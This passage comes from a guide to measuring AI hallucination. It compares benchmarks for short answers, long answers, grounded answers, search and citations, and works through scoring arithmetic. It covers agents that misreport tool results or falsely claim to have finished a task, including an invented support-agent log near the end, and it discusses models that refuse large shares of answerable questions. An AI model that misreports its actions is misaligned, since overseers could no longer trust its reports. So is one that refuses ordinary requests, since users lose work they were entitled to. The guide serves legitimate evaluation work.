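| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 or less | under 50% | about 2–4% | 4% |

Some secondary reports give Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and others give it as 11.4%. Artificial Analysis' own page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the 4.2% figure probably belongs to Argon.

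Argon declined more often than Carbon and must have given noticeably fewer correct answers, so its lower rate doesn't make it the better model. If it had answered half the questions correctly, its Net Score would have been about 48, enough for the top three, but it isn't among them.

The choice between Carbon and Fable 5.1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, Fable scores higher only when k is below about 0.54, meaning a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. A brainstorming tool might meet that condition, but a legal help line would not.

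Operators who specialize in one subject will want to look at the results for their own domain, but these are less precise than the overall score. If the 3,000 questions were spread evenly, each of the six domains would have 500, with a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. Each of the 42 topics would have about 71, with a margin of nearly 12 points, so a 5-point gap between two models on a single topic is weak evidence that one is better.

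### The one-billion-parameter model at the top

In September 2026, the page for the first version by Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The next lowest was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is free and, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run on a laptop.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model declines to answer the vast majority of the questions. It gives a score of −1 but no accuracy, which can be calculated from the score and the published hallucination rate of 1%. If c is the share of correct answers and h is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up h(1 − c) of all questions, and the score divided by 100 is c − h(1 − c). With a score of −1 and h = 0.01, c is 0. Both published figures are rounded, so the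 true accuracy could be as high as about 1%, or about 60 correct answers out of 6,000.

A user on the model's Hugging Face page asked whether such a low rate was a mistake, and called the model "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". OpenBMB, which made the model, replied that the rate is not necessarily a mistake but reflects frequent refusals, and that people should read it together with the answer rate and accuracy.

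A larger model from the same group shows how far the published rate can be from the risk that a user faces. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B attempts 29% of the questions, answers 8% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 22%. These are its results on the first version of the test, next to those of the other two models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong, per question | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per attempt |
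|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | about 24% | about 73% | about 26% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | about 20% | 22% | about 70% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 0–1% | about 1% | 1% | more than half |

About 70% of the answers MiniCPM5-2B gives are false, compared with 26% for Claude Fable 5.1, yet its hallucination rate makes it look more than three times as reliable. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model can't answer correctly. MiniCPM5-2B declines to answer those fairly often, but it can answer very few questions correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* describes the opposite case, a model with a 91% hallucination rate that was still among the most accurate and capable of its time.

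Refusing also earns credit in the wider Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite score for general ability. The index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that never answered a question would get all 5 points for the second part, more than Gemini 4 Carbon gets. Giving accuracy twice the weight reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

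The results of a short-answer test should therefore include at least the share of all questions the model answered correctly and the share it answered wrongly. Readers can work out every other measure from those two, apart from small differences in how the benchmark treats partly correct answers.

### Questions written fresh for each test

All these question sets are fixed, so they can leak into training data. HalluLens avoids this by generating new questions for every run. Its short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 questions.

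Bang and colleagues start from 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality. They sort the pages into ten levels of difficulty using harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a page is linked to the rest of Wikipedia, which roughly indicates how often the subject appears in training data. They draw 500 pages at random from each level and pick one section of each page. A language model writes a question that the section can answer, and writes the reference answer in a separate step. If the section doesn't answer the question, the model writes another one. They discard questions with reference answers of more than ten words, because the test is meant for answers that are single words or short phrases.

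Results are hard to compare from month to month if they vary a lot when the questions change. Bang and colleagues ran the test three times with new questions and found an average standard deviation of less than 1.01 percentage points, and the models kept their relative order. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.7 points when a model attempts 5,000 questions and gets half of them wrong, and more when it attempts fewer. So writing new questions seems to add little noise beyond the chance variation in a sample of that size.

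If two models are each run only once, their scores must still differ by nearly 3 points for the difference to be convincing. The stability also depends on keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Replacing the model that writes the questions may make them harder or easier, so an operator who does this would have to run the old and new versions of the test side by side for a while to link their results.

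Automatically written tests also contain some wrong reference answers. In the sample Bang and colleagues checked, 97.2% were correct, so a perfect model would appear to get nearly 3% of the questions wrong. This hardly mattered for the thirteen models in the paper, which were wrong in 27% to 85% of their attempts. But for a model with a true error rate of 3%, about half of the apparent errors would come from wrong reference answers.

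### Things that do not exist or cannot be known

HalluLens has a separate test, NonExistentRefusal, for questions about invented things. One part uses mixed-up names of species and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and the other uses made-up businesses, events and products, such as a printer from the brand "JetPrintIMIO". The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of prompts where the model supplies information about the invented thing.

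The mixed names are easy to verify because a tester can look them up in a fixed list of species or medicines. Invented businesses are riskier, since no list covers every shop and a plausible name may belong to a real one. A tester should search for each of these names before using it. The test also covers only one way of asking about something that doesn't exist. People also misremember a title, merge two products into one, or paste in a citation that another chatbot made up.

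A related problem is the false premise, where a question asks about real people or things but assumes something untrue about them. "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no answer, because she won only two. The best response corrects the mistake. "I don't know" avoids a false statement but leaves the user believing she won a third, so corrections and abstentions are worth recording separately.

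*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of such questions. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing information, outdated information or no objective answer. In tests of 20 models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them worse at it, by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) helped somewhat, so an operator should run the test with its own system prompt in place. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the result about reasoning may no longer hold.

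### Why false refusals belong in the same test

A model can get a perfect score on invented names by refusing every question. The tester therefore also has to ask questions that have answers and count how often the model declines them. Bang and colleagues call this the false refusal rate and measure it on PreciseWikiQA.

A hypothetical example shows how the two rates trade off. A product receives 10,000 questions a month, and 1% of them are about things that don't exist. Model X invents an answer to 40% of those and declines 4% of the ordinary questions. Model Y invents an answer to 5% of the questions about nonexistent things but declines 50% of the ordinary ones.

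| | Invented answers | Ordinary questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 396 |
| Model Y | 5 | 4,950 |

Compared with X, Y prevents 35 fabrications a month but turns away 4,554 more ordinary questions, or 130 for each fabrication prevented. Most operators would find Y unusable, even though it looks eight times as good as X on the invented-name test alone. The calculation depends heavily on the 1%, which operators have to estimate from their own traffic because no public benchmark can supply it.

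Some of those 4,554 refusals may be justified, however. A model doesn't remember everything it was trained on, and it is right to decline a question it would have answered wrongly. When Bang and colleagues call a refusal false, they assume that the model knew the answer because their questions come from Wikipedia, which it was trained on.

Two of Meta's older models, which are the same size, give a sense of how often that happens. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the questions in PreciseWikiQA and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, only 20%. For every 1,000 questions, the newer model therefore attempted 320 more. It gave about 98 more correct answers and about 223 more wrong ones. So only about three in ten of the extra attempts paid off, and most of the older model's additional "false" refusals had probably spared the user an error. (The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate.)

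Llama and Claude models declined more often when the subject was obscure. Llama 3.1 405B had roughly the same error rate per attempt at every level of obscurity, as one would expect from a model that declines when it is unsure. GPT-4o rarely declined and made more errors on obscure subjects.

The cleanest design pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one. The tester pairs the question about Curie's third Nobel Prize with one asking what year she won her second, which was 1911, and pairs a question about an invented bookstore with one about a real bookstore in the same city. Both questions in a pair have the same form, so a model can't do well by refusing questions of a certain style. The score is the share of pairs in which the model handles both questions correctly, so a model can't raise it by always refusing or always guessing.

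### Long answers, claim by claim

The main methods for grading the claims in a long answer follow the same four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false separately.
2. It drops whatever can't be checked, such as opinions, advice and vague praise.
3. A search finds evidence for each remaining claim.
4. A judge compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported or not.

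The methods differ mainly in the second and third steps. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits biographies into individual claims and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google, 2024) rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, then looks for evidence with Google Search. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on the second step and extracts only verifiable claims.

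LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, uses methods from all three but takes its evidence only from Wikipedia. For each claim, the program gathers the page the prompt came from and pages whose titles contain a name from the prompt. It splits them into short passages and gives the five best matches to the judge. Bang and colleagues leave out web search on purpose, in line with their narrow definition of hallucination. The web search in SAFE or VeriScore is better for an operator that also wants to catch outdated claims.

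Splitting an answer into claims can lose information. In an example from Bang and colleagues, an answer says the flag of the Japanese Empress has a similar chrysanthemum design that is smaller, on a white background, and square. The program extracts the claims that the flag has a chrysanthemum design, that it has a white background, and that it is square. It omits the size comparison, so the answer would still get full marks if the design were larger.

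### Precision, recall and length

Let T be the number of checkable claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is S/T, so an answer with 25 checkable claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 80%.

Precision alone rewards short answers. A model asked for a full account of a cyclone's damage can score 100% with five safe sentences, as long as all of them are supported. SAFE therefore adds a second measure, recall at K. The tester chooses K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain, and recall at K is S/K, capped at 100%. With K = 32, the value in LongWiki, the answer with 20 supported claims has a recall of 20/32, or 62.5%.

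F1 at K is the harmonic mean of the two. For the example it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.625 / (0.8 + 0.625), or 70.2%. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), which here is 40/57. The same calculation for other answers shows what the score favours:

| Answer | Supported | Claims | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 5 | 5 | 100% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
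| The example | 20 | 25 | 80% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| The example, padded | 28 | 45 | 62.2% | 87.5% | 72.7% |
| Long and equally precise | 40 | 50 | 80% | 100% | 88.9% |

The padded answer adds 20 claims to the example, and only 8 of them are supported. Unsupported claims rise from 5 to 17, yet F1 goes up. As with F1 for short answers, an extra claim below K raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1, in this case 35%. It therefore helps to report the number of unsupported claims per answer as well.

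The score also depends on K. With K = 10, the example would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 88.9%, but with K = 64 its F1 would fall to 44.9%. Some questions call for five facts and others for fifty, so a single K won't suit them all. An operator can set K by having a specialist write a few good answers and counting the claims in them. Even then, recall at K only measures quantity, so a summary of a drug's effects can reach 100% while leaving out the one dangerous interaction.

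### What LongWiki found, and how to read it

LongWiki has 250 prompts, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. They all come from the five easier levels of difficulty, because models decline so many questions about obscure subjects that they leave too little text to grade. The refusal rate is a separate metric.

The published results are for models from 2024 and earlier and are now mostly of historical interest, but they still illustrate the effect of answer length. Precision ranged from 38% for Mistral Nemo to 71% for GPT-4o. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than the larger Claude 3 Sonnet (65% versus 57%), but Sonnet's answers contained more supported claims, and both models had an F1 of about 58.5%. Qwen2.5 14B had lower precision than either, 53%, but a higher F1, 60.1%.

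Haiku's reported F1 is 58.5%, but the harmonic mean of its average precision (65.24%) and average recall (58.95%) is 61.9%. The difference probably arises because Bang and colleagues calculate F1 for each answer and then average over the prompts. This never gives a higher result than calculating F1 from the averages, because an answer with high precision and low recall can't make up for one with low precision and high recall. Either order is defensible, but a 3-point difference can change a ranking, so a tester has to use the same order throughout.

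GPT-4o's precision of 71% means that 29% of its claims counted as unsupported, which includes false claims, true claims missing from Wikipedia, and claims for which the search picked the wrong passages. To find out how many were false, people have to check a sample of them. Judges also make mistakes, and long answers give them many chances to. If each answer has 25 claims, the 250 prompts require 6,250 verdicts, more than twice as many as version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience requires.

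Those 6,250 verdicts give less information than 6,250 separate questions would, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. For instance, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get every date in a biography wrong. The margin of error therefore depends mostly on the number of prompts. If precision has a standard deviation of 25 points across answers, 250 prompts give a margin of about 3 points, however many claims each answer contains. A tester who wants a smaller margin should add prompts rather than ask for longer answers.

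## How do you measure answers based on documents or web search?

Many products give a model a contract, a manual or a set of search results and ask it to answer from that text rather than from memory. This makes grading easier, because the tester can compare the answer with the text. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an error when the text lacks the answer, contradicts itself or is wrong.

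### Answers from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding v2 is the document test in Google's FACTS suite. Each prompt contains a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 English words. Hired writers wrote the prompts, which call for long answers and cover fields such as finance, retail, medicine and law. For example, one prompt includes a study of pregnancies in women over 40 and asks for a summary of the outcomes across three kinds of complication. The writers were told to avoid requests that need creativity, expert knowledge or calculation, so a failure should mostly reflect how the model used the document.

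Two judge models then read each response. A judge passes a response only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Version 1 used three other judges, so its scores aren't comparable with those of version 2.

This all-or-nothing rule favours short responses. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A response with 5 claims then passes 90% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 67% of the time. A model could also raise its score by being vague. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a research report, where the response says that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges. Everything in that response is supported, but it is useless. The judges therefore also decide whether a response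 addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. This check catches only responses that are too thin to help, so among adequate responses, shorter ones are still more likely to pass.

This test scores whole responses rather than individual claims, so Gemini 3 Pro's 69% means that 31% of its responses failed. If every response had 14 claims and errors were independent, that failure rate would result from 2.6% of claims being unsupported. The actual share could be higher because errors tend to cluster in the same response, but any responses that failed for vagueness would lower it. An operator who wants to know the share of unsupported claims has to count them directly, as with long answers from memory.

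Summaries are the simplest case, and Vectara, which sells document search and question-answering software, runs a popular leaderboard for them. Each model summarizes the same documents. A detector, a small model trained only for this task, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its document, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara has replaced its original documents with a larger, harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model's old and new hallucination rates aren't comparable.

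The rate here is calculated per summary, so a model that copies out two safe sentences will do well. The rate therefore means little without the average length of the summaries and the share of documents that the model agreed to summarize. The leaderboard is an easy way to narrow down a list of models for summarizing, but it doesn't test how they handle a specific question or a document that doesn't contain the answer.

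### Why a true sentence can fail

Suppose an operator asks for a summary of an employment contract, and the model writes that the employee is entitled to four weeks' notice. The contract doesn't mention notice, but four weeks is the legal minimum. A document test will fail the sentence even though it is true, because the contract doesn't support it. Agnimo and colleagues point out that RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied texts, applies the same rule. Its human annotators marked every passage that conflicted with the text or lacked support in it, even if the passage was correct.

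This strictness is justified because someone who reads a summary of a contract takes each sentence as a report of what the contract contains. If the notice period came from the model's memory, the reader will believe that the parties agreed on it. The model was also lucky this time, and it may fill the gap in the same way when a contract falls under another country's law.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that such a test also measures how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact after being told to use only the document has disobeyed, but this may be little evidence of a tendency to make things up. The objection seems right for products where general knowledge is welcome, such as a study aid that explains a textbook chapter. It is weaker for questions about a contract or a patient's record, where the operator restricts the model to the document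 because additions are dangerous.

A tester can avoid settling the dispute by counting contradictions and additions separately. Every operator treats contradictions as errors. The tester can check the additions against outside sources, and the operator then decides whether the true ones count as errors. If the document supports 17 of a summary's 20 claims and contradicts 1, and the other 2 are true additions, the error rate is 15% if true additions count as errors and 5% if they don't.

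### Documents that lack the answer

Most requests in FACTS Grounding can be fulfilled using the document, but real users also ask about things the document leaves out. FaithEval (Ming et al., 2024) covers this case and two others.

In FaithEval's unanswerable items, the text is on topic but lacks the detail needed to answer the question. In an example from *Thomson*, the question asks whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the text gives carpooling figures only for 2015. In the inconsistent items, two documents disagree, for instance about a character's name. In the counterfactual items, the text contradicts common knowledge. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform that includes FaithEval, the right response is "unknown" for an unanswerable item, "conflict" for an inconsistent one, and whatever the text claims for a counterfactual one. *Thomson* uses 2,400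 unanswerable and 1,500 inconsistent items and leaves out the counterfactual ones.

Bang and colleagues summarize the original results, which are for models from 2024 or earlier. The counterfactual items were especially hard because models often relied on common sense. When the answer was missing, models frequently gave a wrong one confidently.

Operators should be cautious about aiming for a high score on counterfactual items. If a clinic's manual misprints normal body temperature as 27 °C instead of 37, the expected answer is 27, but a nurse would be better off with a response that reports the 27 and warns that it must be a mistake. A grader who looks only for the expected answer might not accept that response, and a model trained to score well could learn to leave the warning out.

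Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* gives more recent figures for missing answers. It tests whether models invent evidence for a metric that the target document doesn't contain, using 204 questions and long stretches of text placed at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is about three answers, which could easily be chance, but Opus 4.8 is too far behind for chance to be a likely explanation. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its entry is labelled "agentic", so it may have had tools that the others lacked. If all 204 questions concern missing metrics, the test needs a companion set of questions that the document does answer, for the same reason that a test of invented names needs one.

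*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a design that produces the companion set automatically. The tester asks the model the same question twice, once with a document that contains the key information (c⁺) and once with a copy in which only that information has been changed, to remove the answer (c⁻). A faithful model answers in the first case and abstains in the second. The paired questions about Marie Curie's second and third Nobel Prizes in the previous section had the same purpose, but here only the document changes, so what the model remembers about the subject is the same in both cases.

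Here are invented results for 200 such pairs:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 180 | 10 | 10 |
| Key passage removed | 50 | 30 | 120 |

Judged by the first row alone, the model looks 90% accurate. The second row shows that it still answered 80 of the 200 questions after the answer was removed from the document, and got 50 of them right. Those 50 came from memory, guessing, or a clue left elsewhere in the document. Some of the 180 correct answers in the first row probably came from memory too. The model must have answered correctly when the answer was present and declined when it was removed in 100 to 120 of the 200 pairs, which gives it a faithfulness score of 50% to 60%.

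The 50 correct answers point to a risk with private documents. What a model remembers often matches a public report, so answering from memory does no visible harm there, but it won't match an unusual clause in an operator's own contracts. It's therefore best to build the pairs from the operator's own documents, by deleting the sentence that contains the answer and having a person check that nothing else in the document reveals it.

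### Questions that need a search

In a search product nobody supplies the right document. The model writes a query, reads what comes back, and either searches again or answers. FACTS Search tests this with 1,884 questions in four groups:

- 328 written by people who were told to avoid anything that the first page of search results would answer.
- 932 made from Wikipedia by replacing a name with a description, so that a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse.
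- 268 that combine several Wikipedia pages. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers.
- 356 that chain together facts from Google's database of people, places and works, such as the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

Three people checked each answer. A question stayed in only if all three found the answer correct, the only one possible, and unlikely to change within five years.

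Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, and gets the same description of it. Otherwise a better score might only reflect a better search engine. The drawback is that an operator whose product uses another engine, or an index of its own files, will get different results.

The benchmark records correct answers, abstentions and the average number of searches. For this selection from the 15 models, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions that Cheng and colleagues report.

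| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 4.28 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 65.0% | 8.1% | 26.9% | 4.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% | 3.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 3.38 |

Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1 gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Access to a search engine evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing when the search fails.

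A low number of searches can mean either that a model searches well or that it stops too soon. Of the five models that searched least, four had the four lowest accuracy scores of the fifteen tested, which suggests that they stopped too early. The fifth, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest. The number of searches is therefore mainly useful for estimating cost.

### Did the model fail to find the source, or fail to use it?

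FACTS Search grades only the final answer. A wrong answer may mean that the search never returned the right page, or that it did and the model misread it. An operator needs to know which happened to decide whether they need a better search index or a better model.

The evidence is in the log. For every question the tester saves the text that the search returned and checks whether it contained what the answer required. For the boxers, that means looking for three birth years, since their sum, 5821, probably isn't on any page. With 1,000 questions the results might look like this:

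| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the search results | 700 | 60 | 20 |
| Answer not in the results | 30 | 140 | 50 |

The search found the needed text for 780 questions, and the model answered 700 of those correctly, or 90%. If the search had always found the text and the model had kept the same accuracy, it would have answered about 897 questions correctly instead of 730. If the search had stayed the same and the model had answered correctly whenever the text was found, the total would have been only 810. On these figures, the operator should improve the search first, though questions whose sources are hard to find may also be harder to answer once the source is found.

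For each of the 140 wrong answers in the second row, the search failed to find the source and the model answered anyway. If the model had abstained whenever the results lacked the answer, the operator would have lost 30 correct answers and avoided 140 wrong ones, without any improvement in the search.

To confirm the diagnosis, the tester can ask the 140 questions again with search switched off and the right page pasted in for each. Any question the model now answers correctly originally failed because of the search, while better search alone wouldn't have fixed the rest.

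Sometimes the model accurately repeats a page that is wrong. Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors as separate from hallucination. The customer still gets a false answer, so the operator should count these cases, but under their own label, because the fix is to choose better sources.

### Citations that exist and citations that support

Search products usually show citations, and readers tend to trust a sentence more when a source follows it. Fan and colleagues, most of them at EPFL in Switzerland, built the HalluHard benchmark to test whether that trust is justified.

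The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on code. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 50 are modelled on bar exams. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, so the set includes both famous and obscure work. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, each based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

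To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three citation subjects and drew 5 claims at random from each response, for up to 1,500 claims per subject and model. The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if it has a reference error, meaning that the cited source doesn't exist or its details are wrong, or a content error, meaning that the source doesn't support the claim. In their example of a content error, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

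A judge can detect this only by reading the source. SAFE, the method for long answers from the previous section, reads search-result snippets and may miss a passage deep inside a document. HalluHard's judge opens web pages and PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds until it has enough evidence. This judge agreed with two human checkers 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE, on a set of about 120 claims.

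Programmers rarely cite sources for a function call, so for code the judge reads the whole response and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist.

These are the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search, in percent:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
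| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cuts Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%. Most of the drop comes from research and medicine. Opus did slightly worse with search on code, as did GPT-5.2 on law, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

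The average also mixes denominators, because three of the rows count claims and the code row counts whole responses. Without the code row, the average for Opus 4.5 goes from 71.5% to 30.6% of claims. An operator should use the row closest to its product and ignore the average.

In the rows that count claims, 84% means that for 84% of the cited claims, the source was missing or didn't support the claim. Some of those claims may still be true, because a model without search has to cite from memory and may well attribute a true finding to the wrong paper. The rate also leaves out claims without a citation, so a model that cites only its safest statements would look better than it is.

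For research questions Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

| Share of claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference error | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content error | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Either | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Content error, when the reference is sound | about 74% | about 24% | about 66% | about 49% |

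Search nearly eliminates invented references, but it does much less to prevent citations to sources that don't support the claim. This problem is worse for GPT-5.2, where the source didn't support about half of the claims that had a sound reference. With search, checking only whether each cited paper exists would catch about 24% of the bad claims from Opus 4.5 and 12% of those from GPT-5.2. Many operators will be tempted to stop at that check because it takes little effort.

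Fan and colleagues think Claude probably made fewer content errors than GPT-5.2 because the two models cited different kinds of sources. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias, whose text it could read. If so, Claude's lower error rate comes partly from choosing easier sources, and a scientist who wants primary literature might not prefer its answers.

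More reasoning before answering had an uneven effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell again to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as reasoning effort increased, which gave them more opportunities for error. An operator should therefore test the reasoning setting it plans to use.

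HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists the same two models with search as the strongest and gives both a hallucination rate of about 30%, although the rate for GPT-5.2 is 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025 and have successors. The distinction between reference and content errors will remain useful after these rates are out of date, and operators can apply it to their own products. They can report the share of claims that carry a citation, the share of citations that lead to a real source, and the share of those sources that support the claim. If 80 of 100 claims have a citation, 75 of the cited sources exist, and 55 of those support what the model wrote, a reader can verify 55 of the 100 claims.

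### Errors that return in later turns

On the three subjects with citations, models made more errors in the later turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model receiving the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, before each new response. A court case invented in the first answer is therefore part of the input for the second. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later.

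In conversations about code, by contrast, error rates fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues observe that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or one unusual case, which leaves less room for invention.

The repeated references show that errors carry over, but carry-over may not explain the whole rise, since at least 80% of the bad references were not repeated. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because they ask for more detail on a subject the model has already covered in outline.

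A tester can separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a harder question by running the second turn twice, once after the model's own first answer and once after a version that a person has corrected. Suppose the error rate is 40% in the first turn, 50% in the second turn after the model's own answer, and 44% after the corrected one. Then 6 of the 10 extra points come from the earlier errors and 4 from the harder question. The operator could address the 6 points by checking citations before the conversation continues, while reducing the other 4 would require a better model or better sources.

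Single-turn tests are enough for a product where people ask one question and leave. They will probably underestimate the error rate of a legal assistant that people use for an hour at a time, and even HalluHard's three turns are short compared with such a session.

### Do tests without search still matter?

Some developers argue that tests of what a model can answer from memory are outdated because chatbots can now look things up, and results on short questions support them. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search, which is close to the best possible score because some of the set's reference answers are wrong. Many users never use a chatbot without search, so it would be misleading to publish a hallucination rate measured without search as the error rate of a product that searches.

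The opposing case is strongest for agents and long documents. FACTS Search questions took an average of about four searches each. At that rate, an agent would need about 400 searches to check every statement in a report with 100 factual statements. Ordinary statements are easier to check, so the real number would be lower, but checking them all would still be too slow and expensive for most products. The agent will therefore look up some statements and write the rest from memory. Other products can't search at all because they run offline or handle confidential material.

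To search when it should, a model also has to identify questions it can't answer from memory. Tests of abstention when answering from memory measure this ability. Fan and colleagues tested it with 350 short questions about obscure real things and invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items. They tended to guess about obscure works of art and little-cited papers, perhaps because they had seen traces of them in training. A model that guesses in such cases may also fail to search, and a test with only invented names would miss this problem.

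The weight a memory test deserves depends on the share of a product's claims that come from search. Let s be that share, e₁ the error rate of those claims and e₂ the error rate of the rest. The overall error rate is s·e₁ + (1 − s)·e₂. If 40% of claims come from search with an error rate of 5%, and the others have an error rate of 10%, the overall rate is 8%. Halving the errors from search lowers it to 7%, and halving the errors from memory lowers it to 5%. If 90% of claims come from search, the overall rate is 5.5%. Halving the errors from search then lowers it to 3.25%, and halving the errors from memory lowers it to 5%, so search would deserve most of the effort.

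The operator has to measure e₂ on claims from its own product. It can't take the value from SimpleQA or another hard test set, especially since a sensible model looks up claims in which it has low confidence and answers only the easy ones from memory. A public memory test can still show which of two models is more likely to guess when it should search.

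## How do you measure false claims by agents, in code and about images?

A tester can check an agent's claims against the log of what it did, package names in code against the registry (a public list of the packages that exist), and a description of an image against the image itself. None of these records is prose. A program can look up a tool call or a package name in seconds, but a person has to write down what an image shows before anyone can grade an answer about it.

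### Reading a report against its log

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, the software around the model (the harness) runs it and returns the output, and the model then writes either another call or a final report for the user. The harness logs every call and output.

Four kinds of error deserve separate counts:

- Invented tool: the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. The harness rejects the call, so an error message marks the spot.
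- Invented argument: the tool exists, but the agent gives it a customer number, file name or address that appears neither in the request nor in any earlier output.
- Misreported result: the call took place, but the report gives a different outcome from the one in the log.
- Action not taken: the report claims something that no successful call in the log did.

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, makes similar distinctions in its instructions to the judge and adds a label for agents that falsely claim to have completed the whole task.

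All four can occur in one short job. Suppose a shop's support agent has tools to find orders, issue refunds and send emails. A manager asks it to refund Dana Reyes's order 4471, cancel the duplicate, and let her know. This is the invented log:

| Step | Call | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find orders for "Dana Reyes" | Orders 4471 and 4472, $80 each; no email address on file |
| 2 | Cancel order 4472 | Error: unknown tool |
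| 3 | Refund order 4471 | $60 refunded, $20 fee withheld |
| 4 | Send email to dana.reyes@example.com | Accepted for delivery |

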